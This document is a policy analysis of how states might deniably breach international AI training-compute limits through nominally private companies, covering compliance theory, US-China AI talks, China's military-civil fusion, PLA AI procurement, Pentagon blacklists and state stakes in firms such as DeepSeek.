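# Military-civil fusion, state-linked AI companies and deniable breaches of international AI limits

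## Breaches by companies and breaches by states

Private companies train most of the world's most capable AI systems, so a government that agreed to limit advanced AI would be making a promise about firms that it does not run, or says it does not run. A firm might break the limit for its own reasons, or the government might use a firm to break it and then deny any involvement. A foreign observer would struggle to tell which had happened. People raise the problem most often about China, whose policy of military-civil fusion joins the civilian and defence economies so that each can use the other's technology, but any state with a capable AI company could attempt a deniable breach. Because the United States and China have no binding limit on AI development between them, the evidence on deniable breaches comes from older arms treaties, hacking, and how governments deal with AI companies now.

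In a hypothetical case, two rival states agree that nobody on their territory will train an AI model with more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations. Two years later, intelligence officers in the first state learn that a private laboratory in the second has nearly finished a training run three times that size. The first government protests. The second replies that it did not order the run, did not know about it, and will investigate. The first government must then decide whether to believe this and, if it does, what to do about the model.

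The agreement in this story is an AI limit, meaning an internationally agreed restriction on developing or deploying advanced AI. It caps training compute, the total number of floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications) used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training passes 10²⁵ operations. A recent AI chip manages very roughly 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, so a run of 3 × 10²⁷ operations lasting a hundred days would need about 350,000 chips. Investigators could look into a claim of ignorance about such a run by tracing who sold the chips and who supplies the electricity.

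Verification is how one party to an agreement checks that another is complying, whether through chip records, inspections or spying. In the story, verification exposed the run but not the government's part in it. Establishing the government's part requires attribution, which means deciding who carried out an act, a question of fact, and whether a state is responsible for it, a question of both fact and law.

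### Voluntary and involuntary defection

*Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988), by the political scientist Robert Putnam, introduced the terms usually used for this problem. It describes international negotiation as a two-level game, in which leaders bargain with foreign governments and, at the same time, with the groups at home whose consent they need. A government's "win-set" is the set of agreements that could win enough support at home, and two governments can reach a lasting deal only if their win-sets overlap.

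An agreement can fail at either level. In voluntary defection, a government could keep its promise but decides that breaking it is more advantageous, as in the prisoner's dilemma. In involuntary defection, leaders intend to keep their promise but cannot, because the agreement fails at home. In 1919 and 1920, for example, the US Senate refused to approve the Treaty of Versailles, which Woodrow Wilson had signed. Putnam accepted that the two kinds of defection can be hard to tell apart in practice, but insisted that their logic differs. Fear of involuntary defection can prevent cooperation just as surely as fear of cheating, because a negotiator gains little from an honest partner who cannot deliver.

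Putnam's main case was failed ratification. In the case of the rogue laboratory, the legislature has approved the agreement and the law is in force, but one firm has ignored it. Calling this involuntary defection extends Putnam's idea, though perhaps not very far, because he used "ratification" for any domestic decision needed to endorse or carry out an agreement. In one of his examples, trade unions in a debtor country refuse to go along with an austerity programme that their government has negotiated with the International Monetary Fund, and an AI company that ignores a cap resembles those unions.

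The comparison fails on visibility. Senate votes and strikes are public, so the foreign partner can see for itself that the government tried and failed. A company trains a model in private, so when the foreign partner sees a breach, the explanation comes from the party with the most to gain from a false one.

In Putnam's two-level game, a negotiator with a small win-set (few deals that could be ratified at home) can extract better terms by saying "I would like to accept, but I could never get it through at home". Governments therefore have an incentive to exaggerate how little they control, which is a further reason to be suspicious of such claims. Those who argue that Beijing would cheat while Washington complied are predicting that China would defect voluntarily and claim the defection was involuntary, but under Putnam's theory any government could do the same.

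### Governments that cannot and governments that will not

In the 1990s, scholars of international law and politics debated how often excuses of this kind are true. Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, both former US officials, argued in *On Compliance* (1993) that states keep most of their treaty commitments most of the time and seldom make a calculated decision to cheat. They attributed failures to vague treaty language, the time a state needs to change its economy and habits, and lack of capacity.

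Whether companies comply depends partly on the state's capacity to regulate them. Chayes and Chayes observed that many treaties formally bind states but aim to change private conduct. An environmental treaty achieves nothing until factories emit less, and to bring that about a government has to pass a law, hire inspectors, gather data and win cases in court. A state can sincerely intend to comply and still do all of this badly. Chayes and Chayes concluded that the parties to a treaty should mostly manage non-compliance through open reporting, talks over disputed cases and technical help. They regarded sanctions as costly, hard to organise and usually ill-suited to the problem.

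George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996). They accepted that compliance was high but disputed what it meant. States choose which treaties to sign, and many treaties require little more than the signatories would have done anyway, so a good record on such treaties is no guide to whether states will comply with treaties that require sacrifices. They measured the "depth" of an agreement by how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. The deeper the agreement, the more a state gains by cheating, and the larger the penalty needed to deter it.

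An example with invented numbers shows what a company adds to their argument. Suppose that secretly exceeding the cap is worth 40 to a government, that its rival would catch the breach 60% of the time, and that the penalty for getting caught is 100. The expected penalty is 0.6 × 100 = 60, which is more than 40, so the government complies. Now suppose the government runs the project through a company and pleads ignorance if it is caught, and that the rival accepts the plea half the time and waives the penalty. The expected penalty falls to 0.6 × 0.5 × 100 = 30, so the government gains by cheating. The rival is still just as likely to catch the breach, but the penalty no longer deters it because the rival sometimes believes the excuse.

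For AI, the reply by Downs, Rocke and Barsoom seems the better guide. A cap that held back the leading laboratories would be a deep agreement by their measure, because governments and investors expect to gain so much by exceeding it. Chayes and Chayes's account still fits some cases. A small state that hosts foreign-owned data centres might well have no official who could tell a training run from ordinary cloud business. Lack of capacity is a less credible excuse for a great power with a large security service and several hundred thousand chips on its soil. Capacity is also partly a choice, since a government that signs a limit and then never funds an inspectorate has chosen not to know what its companies are doing.

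### Directed, tolerated and unknown breaches

Classifying breaches by what the government knew and did is more useful than classifying them by guilt or innocence. In a directed breach, the government ordered the company to exceed the limit. In a tolerated breach, it knew about the breach and let the company continue. Both are deliberate cheating if the government claimed to be complying throughout. In an unknown breach, the government did not know. In a fourth case, the government knew and wanted to stop the run but could not, perhaps because a court had suspended its order or the company had moved the work to data centres abroad. That breach is involuntary, like an unknown one, but the government cannot plead ignorance.

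Jason Healey, then at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, made finer distinctions for cyberattacks in *Beyond Attribution* (2012). Healey thought that analysts spent too much effort tracing the machine or person behind an attack, when leaders needed to know which country to hold responsible. His "spectrum of state responsibility" has ten steps. At the lowest step, the government forbids the attack and helps to stop it. At the second, it forbids the attack but lacks the means to stop it. In the next five, it ignores the attack, encourages it, gives the attackers some support, coordinates them, or orders the attack outright. The last three involve the government's own forces, either acting under orders, working jointly with outsiders, or out of control.

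| Breach | The government's part | Nearest steps on Healey's spectrum | Response that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directed | Ordered it | Coordinated, ordered | Penalise the state; suspend matching obligations |
| Tolerated | Knew, could have stopped it, did not | Ignored, encouraged, supported | Set a deadline, then penalise the state |
| Known but beyond its control | Knew, tried, failed | Prohibited but inadequate | Offer help; act jointly against the company |
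| Unknown | Did not know | None until someone tells it | Notify, share evidence, watch what it does |

In every row, the run must stop and nobody may use or copy the model. A model trained above the cap is just as capable whether or not a minister approved it, so a government's innocence does not make its rival any safer. The rows differ in what else should happen. Fining the company is pointless if it was following state orders, because the state can refund the fine. Suspending the agreement over a breach the government did not know about is harmful, because it punishes a government that was keeping its word and shows it that compliance brings no benefit.

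The opposite mistake is just as harmful. If the other state directed the breach but the first government in the example assumes that state was unaware, the first government hands over its evidence, reveals how it detected the run, and waits while the laboratory finishes.

Real cases will not fit neatly into the rows. Healey's middle steps cover a government that gives no order but supplies money, cheap electricity or a hint that it will not look closely, and an AI company with state investors and state customers could receive all of these in the ordinary course of business. He also has a category for government forces out of control, which would cover a ministry or military unit that commissioned the run without telling the leadership. If the government then denied knowing about the run, the denial might be true of the president but not of the state, because one of the state's own bodies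 had ordered it.

Healey's spectrum also assumes that the victim of a cyberattack will notice it and complain, which alerts the other government. A training run over the cap harms nobody while it is under way, so the host government could be unaware of it for months, or pretend to be. Once a foreign government names the laboratory and says where the chips are, the host government knows about the breach. It then stops the run, tries and fails to stop it, or lets it continue, and within weeks that response moves the case into another row.

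### The US-China AI dialogue and incident channel

That makes it somewhat important whether the two leading AI powers have an agreed way to give each other such notice. On paper, they have had one since September 2026.

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times that year before December, in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng met in New York for talks that centred on trade and AI (Reuters, *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI*, 2026). China's commerce ministry afterwards called this the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026), though American and Chinese officials had already met once on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, under the Biden administration. Days later, at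 the end of Xi's state visit, both governments announced a standing dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

Even the two governments' announcements, both printed in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), differ. The United States announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for the technology, and promised the next exchange "by November 2026". China kept to "AI" and promised it "in November 2026". More seriously, neither government has defined an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear what would be grave enough to use the channel for, or what each side would tell the other. Chayes and Chayes listed this sort of vagueness among the causes of non-compliance.

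Bessent has said that either side should be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its own models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*. The article also noted that nobody had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. The channel might also carry accusations about the other side's laboratories, but no published text provides for them.

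There appears to be no public announcement that the November exchange took place. On 10 November Bessent still expected the Shenzhen meeting to advance the dialogue, with the two sides comparing how they test advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met there on 19 November. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), says Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, but does not mention a dialogue session or the channel. The next day Bessent described an understanding that no major military operation should start without a human involved, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported, but he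 did not mention a session either. The two delegations may have held one quietly on the margins, but if so neither has published a result.

The understanding on military AI is the most concrete result from Shenzhen. Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how it would work. The understanding covers what armed forces do with AI and does not restrict what a company may train.

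It is unclear whether the two governments will move next to limit training. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science and technology office, wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). But the legal scholar Gilad Abiri argued in a Chinese-language essay for Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), that an incident channel only helps after something has gone wrong, so the two governments should next discuss what a developer must do before it releases a powerful system. If the governments ever agreed on such a duty, a company could break it and its government could deny responsibility for the breach. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20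 summit in Miami.

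## China's military-civil fusion policy and the companies it reaches

If a Chinese laboratory broke an international limit on AI and Beijing denied any involvement, many American officials would reply that under military-civil fusion no Chinese company is really separate from the state. In October 2019, Vice President Mike Pence said that companies in China had to share their technology with the army "by law and presidential fiat". Secretary of State Mike Pompeo made the same claim three months later. Some specialists think Pence and Pompeo described what the policy aims for as if it had already been achieved. The dispute is partly about how many companies the policy has drawn in, and partly about whether a company that sells to the army also obeys it.

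### From Deng's arms factories to Xi's commission

In 1978 Deng Xiaoping introduced civil-military integration, which encouraged state-owned arms makers to help the civilian economy by producing civilian and dual-use goods. President Hu Jintao introduced the present term, military-civil fusion, in 2007, according to *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). By then the army also wanted technology from civilian firms. In CNAS's *Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (2021), Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai described an arms industry of sluggish state conglomerates, cut off from the commercial firms where most new technology was appearing, and interpreted the policy as an attempt to fix these weaknesses.

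Xi Jinping raised military-civil fusion to a national strategy in 2015, as Martinson (2026) recounted in *The Staged Death of China's Military-Civil Fusion*. In 2017 the Communist Party set up a central commission for it, with Xi as first director. The provinces then created their own commissions, each with an office for daily work. In October 2017 the Party also wrote the strategy into its charter, which binds Party members but is not the national constitution. Kania and Laskai found that local governments carried out the policy inconsistently, through scattered industrial parks and development zones, despite Beijing's talk of "top-level design".

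The policy mostly offers companies opportunities and incentives. Since 2015 the army has put more of its tenders on public platforms, where firms without military connections can find them and bid. Firms need a licence to develop or produce advanced weapons, and about 1,000 private firms held the main one in 2016. The licensing rules barred companies with foreign investors, including investors from Hong Kong. Unless officials made an exception, this excluded many of China's best-known technology firms, several of which had raised money abroad. Qihoo 360, a cybersecurity company, left the American stock market and relisted in China, apparently to show its loyalty.

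Kania and Laskai counted more than 35 military-civil fusion investment funds set up since 2015, with a planned total of over $68.5 billion. They doubted that the funds had raised or spent all of it, and suspected that some of the money went back to the state arms makers. Registered suppliers can also receive subsidies, and a firm that does well on a public contract may be invited to bid for contracts that the army never advertises.

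Civilian and military organizations work together most closely in shared laboratories. The search company Baidu and China Electronics Technology Group Corporation, a state-owned maker of military electronics, had a joint laboratory that reportedly worked on AI for command and control. In Qingdao, a national marine laboratory and the navy's submarine academy founded a joint laboratory in 2016. Its researchers fitted underwater gliders with acoustic sensors for hunting submarines.

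### A term that left the documents

That laboratory later dropped "military-civil fusion" from its name and is now called a laboratory for applied marine science and technology. Martinson found many other signs that the term was being removed. Xi seems to have last used it in public in 2019, and it does not appear in the 2021 five-year plan or in the government's annual work reports after 2019. Companies have also avoided the term. The Wire China's *China's Military-Civil Defusion* (2024) reported that listed firms were obscuring the name of a major state investment fund that backs dual-use technology.

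Martinson's explanation is that American pressure had made it harmful to use the term "military-civil fusion". In May 2020 Donald Trump suspended entry for Chinese students and researchers linked to the strategy, and that November he restricted American investment in companies that supported the army. The work itself continued. The Party charter still listed the strategy after its 2022 revision, and Shandong province's fusion commission was still operating in 2025. Guangdong's published plan for 2021 to 2025 hardly mentions fusion, but an appendix announces a separate provincial plan for its "deep development", which nobody has released.

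McFaul and colleagues say the reasons for the term's decline are unclear, though they agree that Beijing's aims have not changed. Martinson's timing fits his explanation well, and the renamed laboratory is hard to explain otherwise, but no leaked instruction to drop the term has turned up to confirm it.

The current five-year plan, for 2026 to 2030, fits the pattern. Chapter 56 of the National People's Congress' *China 15th Five Year Plan* (2026) never uses the term military-civil fusion (军民融合). Its title refers instead to consolidating and improving the "integrated national strategic system and capabilities". But the contents are familiar. The chapter calls for common military and civilian standards, shared resources, and a "green channel", or fast track, for bringing frontier civilian technology into military use. EUCLERA's English translation, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*,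 has only "channel" here, which loses the sense of speed.

Xi was already calling for integrated national strategies and strategic capabilities in his October 2017 report to the Party congress, when official documents often mentioned military-civil fusion. IDSA's *China Pursues 'National Strategic Integration' for its Centenary Goals* describes this integrated system as the successor to fusion, but the system was the goal that fusion was meant to reach. Officials still name that goal but no longer mention fusion.

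The chapter calls for major infrastructure to meet defence requirements in full, which could matter for an AI limit. It does not specify there whether large data centres count, but if they do, the army would have a recognised say in how companies build the data centres where they train their models.

In *New Five-Year Plan Could Boost PLA Combat Power*, Tang compares the defence chapters of the three five-year plans issued under Xi and finds many of the same measures in each. Tang takes the repetition as a sign that the earlier attempts disappointed. The army's newspaper complained in 2019 that civilian participation was slow or stalling in some regions. Tang also reasons that civilian firms would not need a fast track if ordinary procurement worked well for them. But Tang thinks new regulations and the recent purges of senior officers may make officials take the measures more seriously this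 time.

### Who wins the army's AI contracts

The CSET study is the best public evidence of how many companies have joined in, which plans and charters cannot show. McFaul and colleagues collected 2,857 notices, published between January 2023 and December 2024, in which the People's Liberation Army announced the winner of an AI-related contract. They found the notices with keyword searches and language models, used the models to extract the bidders, winners and prices, and checked a sample by hand. They counted a wide range of products as AI-related, from language models and drones to logistics systems and virtual-reality trainers.

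The notices name 1,560 different winners. The researchers examined the 338 that won at least two contracts, after crediting subsidiaries' contracts to their parent organisations. They sorted these into state-owned enterprises, research institutions and "nontraditional vendors", meaning companies that report no state ownership. Nontraditional vendors made up 243 of the 338, close to three-quarters, and won 764 contracts, more than either of the other groups.

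At the top of the table things look different. Eleven of the fifteen most successful suppliers were state-owned enterprises or research institutions tied to the defence sector. China Electronics Technology Group Corporation, Baidu's former partner, came first among the state firms with 90 contracts. The state firms also won the big ones:

| Supplier | Total value of contracts | Average contract | Share of recorded bids that won |
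|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned enterprises | $242.9 million | $747,340 | 63% |
| Companies reporting no state ownership | $100.8 million | $170,048 | 61% |
| Universities and research institutes | $43.4 million | $161,438 | 61% |

The last column overstates how often firms win, because each notice lists only the three most competitive bids and omits many losing ones. Still, among the recorded bids, the private firms won about as often as the state firms, which is surprising in a market that state conglomerates have dominated for decades.

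About three-quarters of the notices give a price, and those prices total $535.5 million over two years, a tiny sum compared with a military budget of several hundred billion dollars a year. The true total is almost certainly larger, because the researchers used only public notices, which leave out classified purchases. They also lacked a set of contracts from the first four months of 2023.

The ownership figures need the most caution because they rely on what companies said about themselves, and the researchers expect that many of the apparently private vendors have indirect or hidden ties to the state. The most successful vendor they counted as private, iFlytek Digital, won 20 contracts, including one for a speech-processing and translation system. It was a subsidiary of iFlytek, a large AI company with links to the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences, until iFlytek sold its shares in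 2021. The ultimate beneficiaries of the new ownership group were iFlytek executives. On paper, the army's supplier is now separate from iFlytek. A government that wanted to distance itself from a training run could arrange the same kind of separation, and a foreign investigator would need to trace the owners by name to find the connection.

McFaul and colleagues say it is unclear whether military-civil fusion is the reason the 243 private vendors sell to the military, so their number does not prove that the policy has worked. Firms have commercial reasons to bid, since military contracts can pay better than the crowded civilian market, and an army that wants AI will buy from private companies if that is where the engineers are.

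Most of these vendors also seem unlikely to break a training cap. After iFlytek Digital, the most successful were PIESAT, which works with satellite imagery, and JOUAV, which makes drones. A company that wins $170,000 contracts for specialised software needs far fewer than several hundred thousand chips.

### DeepSeek in military tenders

The laboratories that do train very large models appear in the tenders because the military asks for tools built on their models. In *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, written for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, Cheung and Lau (2025) identify dozens of military procurement documents over six months that asked for tools built on the models of DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI developers. These are a small share of the notices on the platform, which carries around 25,000 a day. Reuters, which received the findings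 before publication, could not verify all the tenders, and DeepSeek did not answer its questions, according to NDTV's *Robot Dogs, AI Drone Swarms*. In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, CSET researchers also describe military requests to deploy models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and iFlytek.

Private companies won most of the contracts that Cheung and Lau examined. One of the biggest went to 100 Trust, a privately owned firm in Shanxi province. It sells computing equipment based on Huawei's processors and AI chips and is eligible for classified work.

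These winners are integrators, meaning they adapt an existing model and install it on the customer's machines. DeepSeek publishes the weights of its main models, the numbers a model has learned in training, so an integrator can download one without asking or telling DeepSeek. Alibaba does the same with many of its Qwen models. A tender that names DeepSeek is therefore good evidence that the army wants the technology, but very weak evidence that DeepSeek agreed to be involved.

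Military researchers disagree about how useful DeepSeek's models are. Some at the National University of Defense Technology praise them for needing less computing power, which would help on drones and ships with poor connections. Researchers at an artillery academy object that the R1 model is too big for small drones, while the more compact V3 reasons less deeply and sometimes proposes overly aggressive targets. Others worry that adversaries could study and manipulate a model whose workings are partly public.

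An army that can download good models has less reason to order a company to train one in secret. It has more reason if the best models stop being public, or if an AI limit keeps laboratories from training the models it wants.

### Selling to the army and obeying it

Pence and Pompeo were talking about companies obeying the state, but much of the evidence since offered in support of them is about sales. Kania and Laskai found no law of the kind the two men had in mind. China's legislature had begun drafting a law on military-civil fusion, but the drafting had stalled. The security and intelligence statutes impose broad duties to assist the state, but Kania and Laskai consider them too vague to support routine compulsory transfers of technology to the army.

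Chinese experts estimated in 2019 that only 2% of the country's private high-tech enterprises did any defence work, up from less than 1% in 2010. Civilian customers often paid better, defence work involved heavy paperwork, and companies with customers abroad had to consider their reputations. Some companies also resisted civilian officials. When the internet regulator demanded user data from Didi, the ride-hailing company at first held back, then handed the data over as paper printouts, which are far harder to analyse. Tencent and Alibaba initially refused to give the central bank customer data for its credit-scoring programme.

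The 2% figure is dated. In the CSET data, 3,789 organisations bid for the army's AI work, a much more active market than the one Kania and Laskai described, though the two counts measure different things. In testimony to a US congressional commission, *The Competitive Challenge of Military-Civil Fusion*, Kania (2023) called the policy a consequential part of Beijing's strategy for overtaking the United States.

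The 2021 analysis holds up better on obedience, including the part that favours Pence and Pompeo. Kania and Laskai accept that if the Chinese state badly wants something from a company, it can get it without a law, because the company has no independent court to turn to and cannot safely complain to the press. They doubt only that officials do this routinely, or that an innovative arms industry could rely on it. Their argument is sound for an arms industry, which needs thousands of willing suppliers, but it is much less reassuring about a deniable breach of an AI limit, which would need only one company to comply once.

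A company's sales record is a poor guide to whether its government ordered a breach. A contract for a translation system, for example, entitles the army to that system but gives it no say over the size of the next model the vendor trains. A laboratory that has never sold the army anything could still receive a private instruction from officials that it dare not ignore. Military sales are still useful evidence that the army had a reason to want the model, and that the company already had staff with security clearances and private channels through which an instruction could pass.

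The stories of resistance make it easier to believe that a company might break a limit against Beijing's wishes. But Didi and Alibaba were stalling on requests that officials were waiting for them to meet, and hiding a hundred-day training run from those officials would be far bolder.

### The Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies

Under section 1260H of the defence authorisation act for 2021, the Pentagon publishes a list each year of "Chinese military companies" that operate in the United States. A company can qualify if China's army owns or controls it, directly or indirectly, or if it is a "military-civil fusion contributor" to the country's defence industrial base. Many kinds of tie can make a company a contributor, including a military production licence, a base in a military-civil fusion zone, or affiliation with the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which can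 include research partnerships.

In June 2026 the Pentagon added Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD, among others, to its list. Tencent had been on it since 2025. The Pentagon gave Alibaba's affiliation with China's industry ministry as its reason for listing the company. That ministry supervises the seven universities closest to the defence sector, but it also regulates telecommunications and the internet, so it would be hard to run a large Chinese technology company without dealing with it.

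Listing restricts Pentagon contracts with the company and, from 2027, Pentagon purchases of its products through third parties, according to Baptista and Chen's *Alibaba wins injunction against Pentagon contract restrictions tied to China blacklist* (2026). It is not a formal sanction. Alibaba sued the same month. It says it has no military ties, takes no part in military-civil fusion, and builds its products for retail, logistics and business computing. Officials had briefly posted the list in February before withdrawing it, and Alibaba says it then spent months sending the Pentagon evidence without getting a reply. China's foreign ministry has accused Washington of stretching the idea of national security to hold back foreign companies, according to *阿里巴巴起诉美国涉军黑名单获法院支持* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik.

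Alibaba's denial is difficult to check. Kania and Laskai noted in 2021 that its cloud business appeared to support data centres for military-civil fusion projects, and that one of its vice presidents had spoken at or taken part in a military conference on big data. The army has since asked suppliers for tools that use Alibaba's models. All of this could be true even if Alibaba takes no military orders.

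Several companies have challenged their Pentagon designations in court, with mixed results. The phone maker Xiaomi sued first, in 2021, under an older version of the law. The Pentagon had cited Xiaomi's investments in AI and 5G and a state award given to its founder, Lei Jun, for services to Chinese socialism. The judge ruled that this was not substantial evidence that the Chinese state or army controlled or was affiliated with Xiaomi, and blocked the designation. The Pentagon then withdrew it. AMEC, which makes equipment for chip factories, also came off the list after suing.

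The government did better under the newer law. In July 2025 a federal judge in Washington upheld the listing of Hesai, which makes laser sensors for cars. The judge held that a company could contribute to the defence industrial base by making goods with substantial military as well as civilian uses, so the Pentagon did not need to show that the army directed the firm. In September 2025 the same judge upheld the listing of DJI, the largest drone maker. The judge rejected several of the Pentagon's reasons, including its claim that the Communist Party owned or controlled the company, but accepted that DJI had received state support as a recognised technology centre and that its drones had military uses.

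In August 2026 an appeals court saw merit in DJI's argument that the unclassified record did not support the Pentagon's conclusion, and told the lower court to reconsider. The case is ongoing. That same month, the biotechnology company WuXi AppTec won a preliminary injunction against its own listing.

Alibaba's victory in October was over a lobbying ban rather than its listing. A law that took effect in the summer barred the Pentagon from doing business with any company whose lobbyists also worked for a listed Chinese firm, and Washington's big lobbying firms hurried to drop their Chinese clients. A judge in California gave Alibaba temporary relief in July, as reported in The Straits Times' *Alibaba gets reprieve on lobbying ban tied to US blacklist* (2026). On 26 October she granted a preliminary injunction that stops the Pentagon from refusing contracts to companies because they share lobbyists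 with Alibaba. Alibaba stays on the list, and the court will decide separately whether to remove it, according to Dow Jones' *Alibaba Scores U.S. Legal Win in Pentagon Lobbying Ban Challenge* (2026). Two BYD subsidiaries have also challenged the lobbying ban in court on free-speech grounds.

This record suggests that outsiders have trouble identifying state-linked companies. The Pentagon can draw on American intelligence, yet it listed Xiaomi on evidence that failed at its first court hearing. It may have had better evidence that it was unwilling to reveal in open court, and any government that accused a foreign laboratory of breaking an AI limit would face the same difficulty. Missing a company that does have state links is probably a more common mistake than listing one that doesn't. McFaul and colleagues found that the vast majority of the private vendors and research institutions in their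 data, all of them repeat suppliers to the Chinese army, were under no American sanctions.

The official test for a Chinese military company has also become easier to meet. Under the reading in the Hesai case, a company can qualify because of what it makes and which ministry it works with, even if no officer has ever told it what to do. That may be a reasonable rule for deciding whom the Pentagon should buy from, but it would not help a government work out whether Beijing had ordered Alibaba to train a forbidden model.

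## State shareholdings and Party organisations inside Chinese AI companies

The state's shareholdings in AI companies are easier to check than the orders it gives them, because China keeps a public register of companies. Anyone with access to a data service such as Qichacha can look up a laboratory's owners, or at least the partnerships that hold its shares. The state gains influence inside companies mainly by owning most of the shares, buying a minority stake through an investment fund, taking a special management share, or working through a Party organisation among the staff. These channels differ considerably in what officials can learn about a training run and whether they can stop or order one.

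### Four channels into a company

Majority ownership gives officials the most control. At a state-owned enterprise such as China Telecom or China Mobile, both of which train their own language models, the Party's personnel departments choose the top managers, and the company's Party committee discusses major decisions before the board votes on them. Officials can demand records and order or cancel projects. Beijing would find it very hard to disown a breach by such a company. But the state is not the majority owner of any of the best-known Chinese developers: DeepSeek, Alibaba, ByteDance, Moonshot, Zhipu and MiniMax.

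A government guidance fund is an investment fund that a ministry, province or city sets up with public money to attract private money and steer both towards favoured industries. *Understanding Chinese Government Guidance Funds* (Luong, Arnold and Murphy, 2021) counted more than 1,700 of them by early 2020, though they had raised less than half of what they planned. A fund's rights over a company depend on its contract. It usually receives regular accounts, and it may be able to veto a sale of the company or a new issue of shares. It can rarely give the company orders, but many Chinese investors, including state funds, have clauses that require the company or its founder to buy back the shares if the company misses a target. Some state-backed funds have sued founders to enforce these clauses, so a founder who has signed one has a reason to keep the fund happy.

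A special management share, often called a golden share, is a small state holding, usually about 1%, that carries more rights than a stake of that size normally would. China's internet regulator issued rules in 2017 that call for such shares at some online news services. In April 2021 a company owned by three state bodies bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese unit for 2 million yuan, about $300,000, and chose one of the unit's three directors, an official from the regulator. According to the Financial Times, the unit's charter gave that director a say over strategy, mergers and senior managers' pay, as well as the power to appoint the head of the committee that polices content. In January 2023 a fund with ties to the regulator took 1% of an Alibaba media unit in Guangzhou and also got a board seat.

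An official who holds one of three board seats can learn whatever comes before the board and block whatever the charter says needs that director's consent, but cannot order a training run if the other two directors refuse. The official's influence also depends on which part of the company the state holds shares in. TikTok, which ByteDance runs for users outside China, says the state's 1% holding exists because Chinese news licences require it, and concerns Chinese apps such as Douyin and Toutiao. If ByteDance pays for its largest models through another subsidiary, the official on the media unit's board may never see the budget.

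The Party's charter requires a Party organisation wherever three or more Party members work, and the Company Law obliges companies to provide the conditions for its activities. In state-owned enterprises this organisation has a leading role. In private companies the charter gives it vaguer tasks, such as promoting Party policy, seeing that the company obeys the law, and leading the trade union. There it has no formal power to block or order a project, but it may still learn a lot about the company's work, because its members include engineers and its secretary is often a senior manager.

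Officials can make companies comply without any of these arrangements. In April 2018, three years before the state bought its 1% stake, ByteDance's founder Zhang Yiming apologised in public after regulators closed a joke-sharing app that the company ran. He promised to strengthen Party work at ByteDance and said that it would expand its team of content reviewers from 6,000 to 10,000.

### DeepSeek takes outside money

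Until 2026 DeepSeek relied on money from its founder Liang Wenfeng's hedge fund. In June of that year it closed its first outside funding round, worth about 51 billion yuan ($7.5 billion). Liang was the largest investor, with around 20 billion yuan, according to Jiang (2026), in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*. Some observers had expected the state's main semiconductor fund, the Big Fund, to lead the round.

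Tencent, the battery maker CATL and the other commercial investors put their money into a partnership that Liang runs. They got a share of any profits but no votes, could not sell for five years, and did not expect board seats, according to a report by The Information relayed by Chinese media, including 金融界's *中国AI行业最大单轮融资* (2026). The one exception was the National AI Industry Investment Fund, which the state set up in January 2025 with about 60 billion yuan, most of it from the Big Fund. It bought shares in DeepSeek directly, reportedly for 1 billion yuan, kept its votes, and could sell at any time.

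郑 (2026), in *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？*, put the state fund's investment in DeepSeek at about 980 million yuan, and that figure looks right. In July the company register showed the state fund holding about 0.28% of DeepSeek, according to 东方财富网's *DeepSeek首轮融资落地 腾讯、宁德时代、国家人工智能产业基金悉数入股* (2026). Anhui Korrun, a luggage maker, told the stock exchange that a fund it had invested in paid 2.9 billion yuan for 0.8265% of DeepSeek, which implies that the whole company is worth about 351 billion yuan. AsiaOne's *Chinese filing implies DeepSeek valuation of around $67b* (2026) cautioned that this is only an implied value, because Korrun's filing does not specify what kind of shares the fund bought. At that value, the state fund's 0.28% is worth about 980 million yuan, or 1.9% of the funding round.

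### What 0.28% buys

A 0.28% stake gives the fund almost no voting power. Chinese company law requires two-thirds of the votes for major decisions, such as a merger or a change to the charter, so a shareholder needs more than a third to block one. The published accounts mention no board seat or veto for the fund. DeepSeek's shareholder agreement is not public and might grant either, but there is no evidence so far that the holding is a special management share.

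The stake is much more useful as a source of information. DeepSeek is a limited liability company, and since July 2024 the law has let any shareholder in such a company, however small its stake, ask in writing to inspect the account books and the vouchers behind them. The company can refuse if it has good reason to suspect an improper purpose, and the shareholder can then sue. Tencent invested about ten times as much as the state fund, but it is a partner in Liang's partnership rather than a shareholder in DeepSeek, so by default it can inspect only the partnership's books, which would show little beyond a holding in DeepSeek. The state fund can ask for DeepSeek's invoices for chips, rented servers and electricity, from which an engineer could estimate fairly well how much computing the company was doing.

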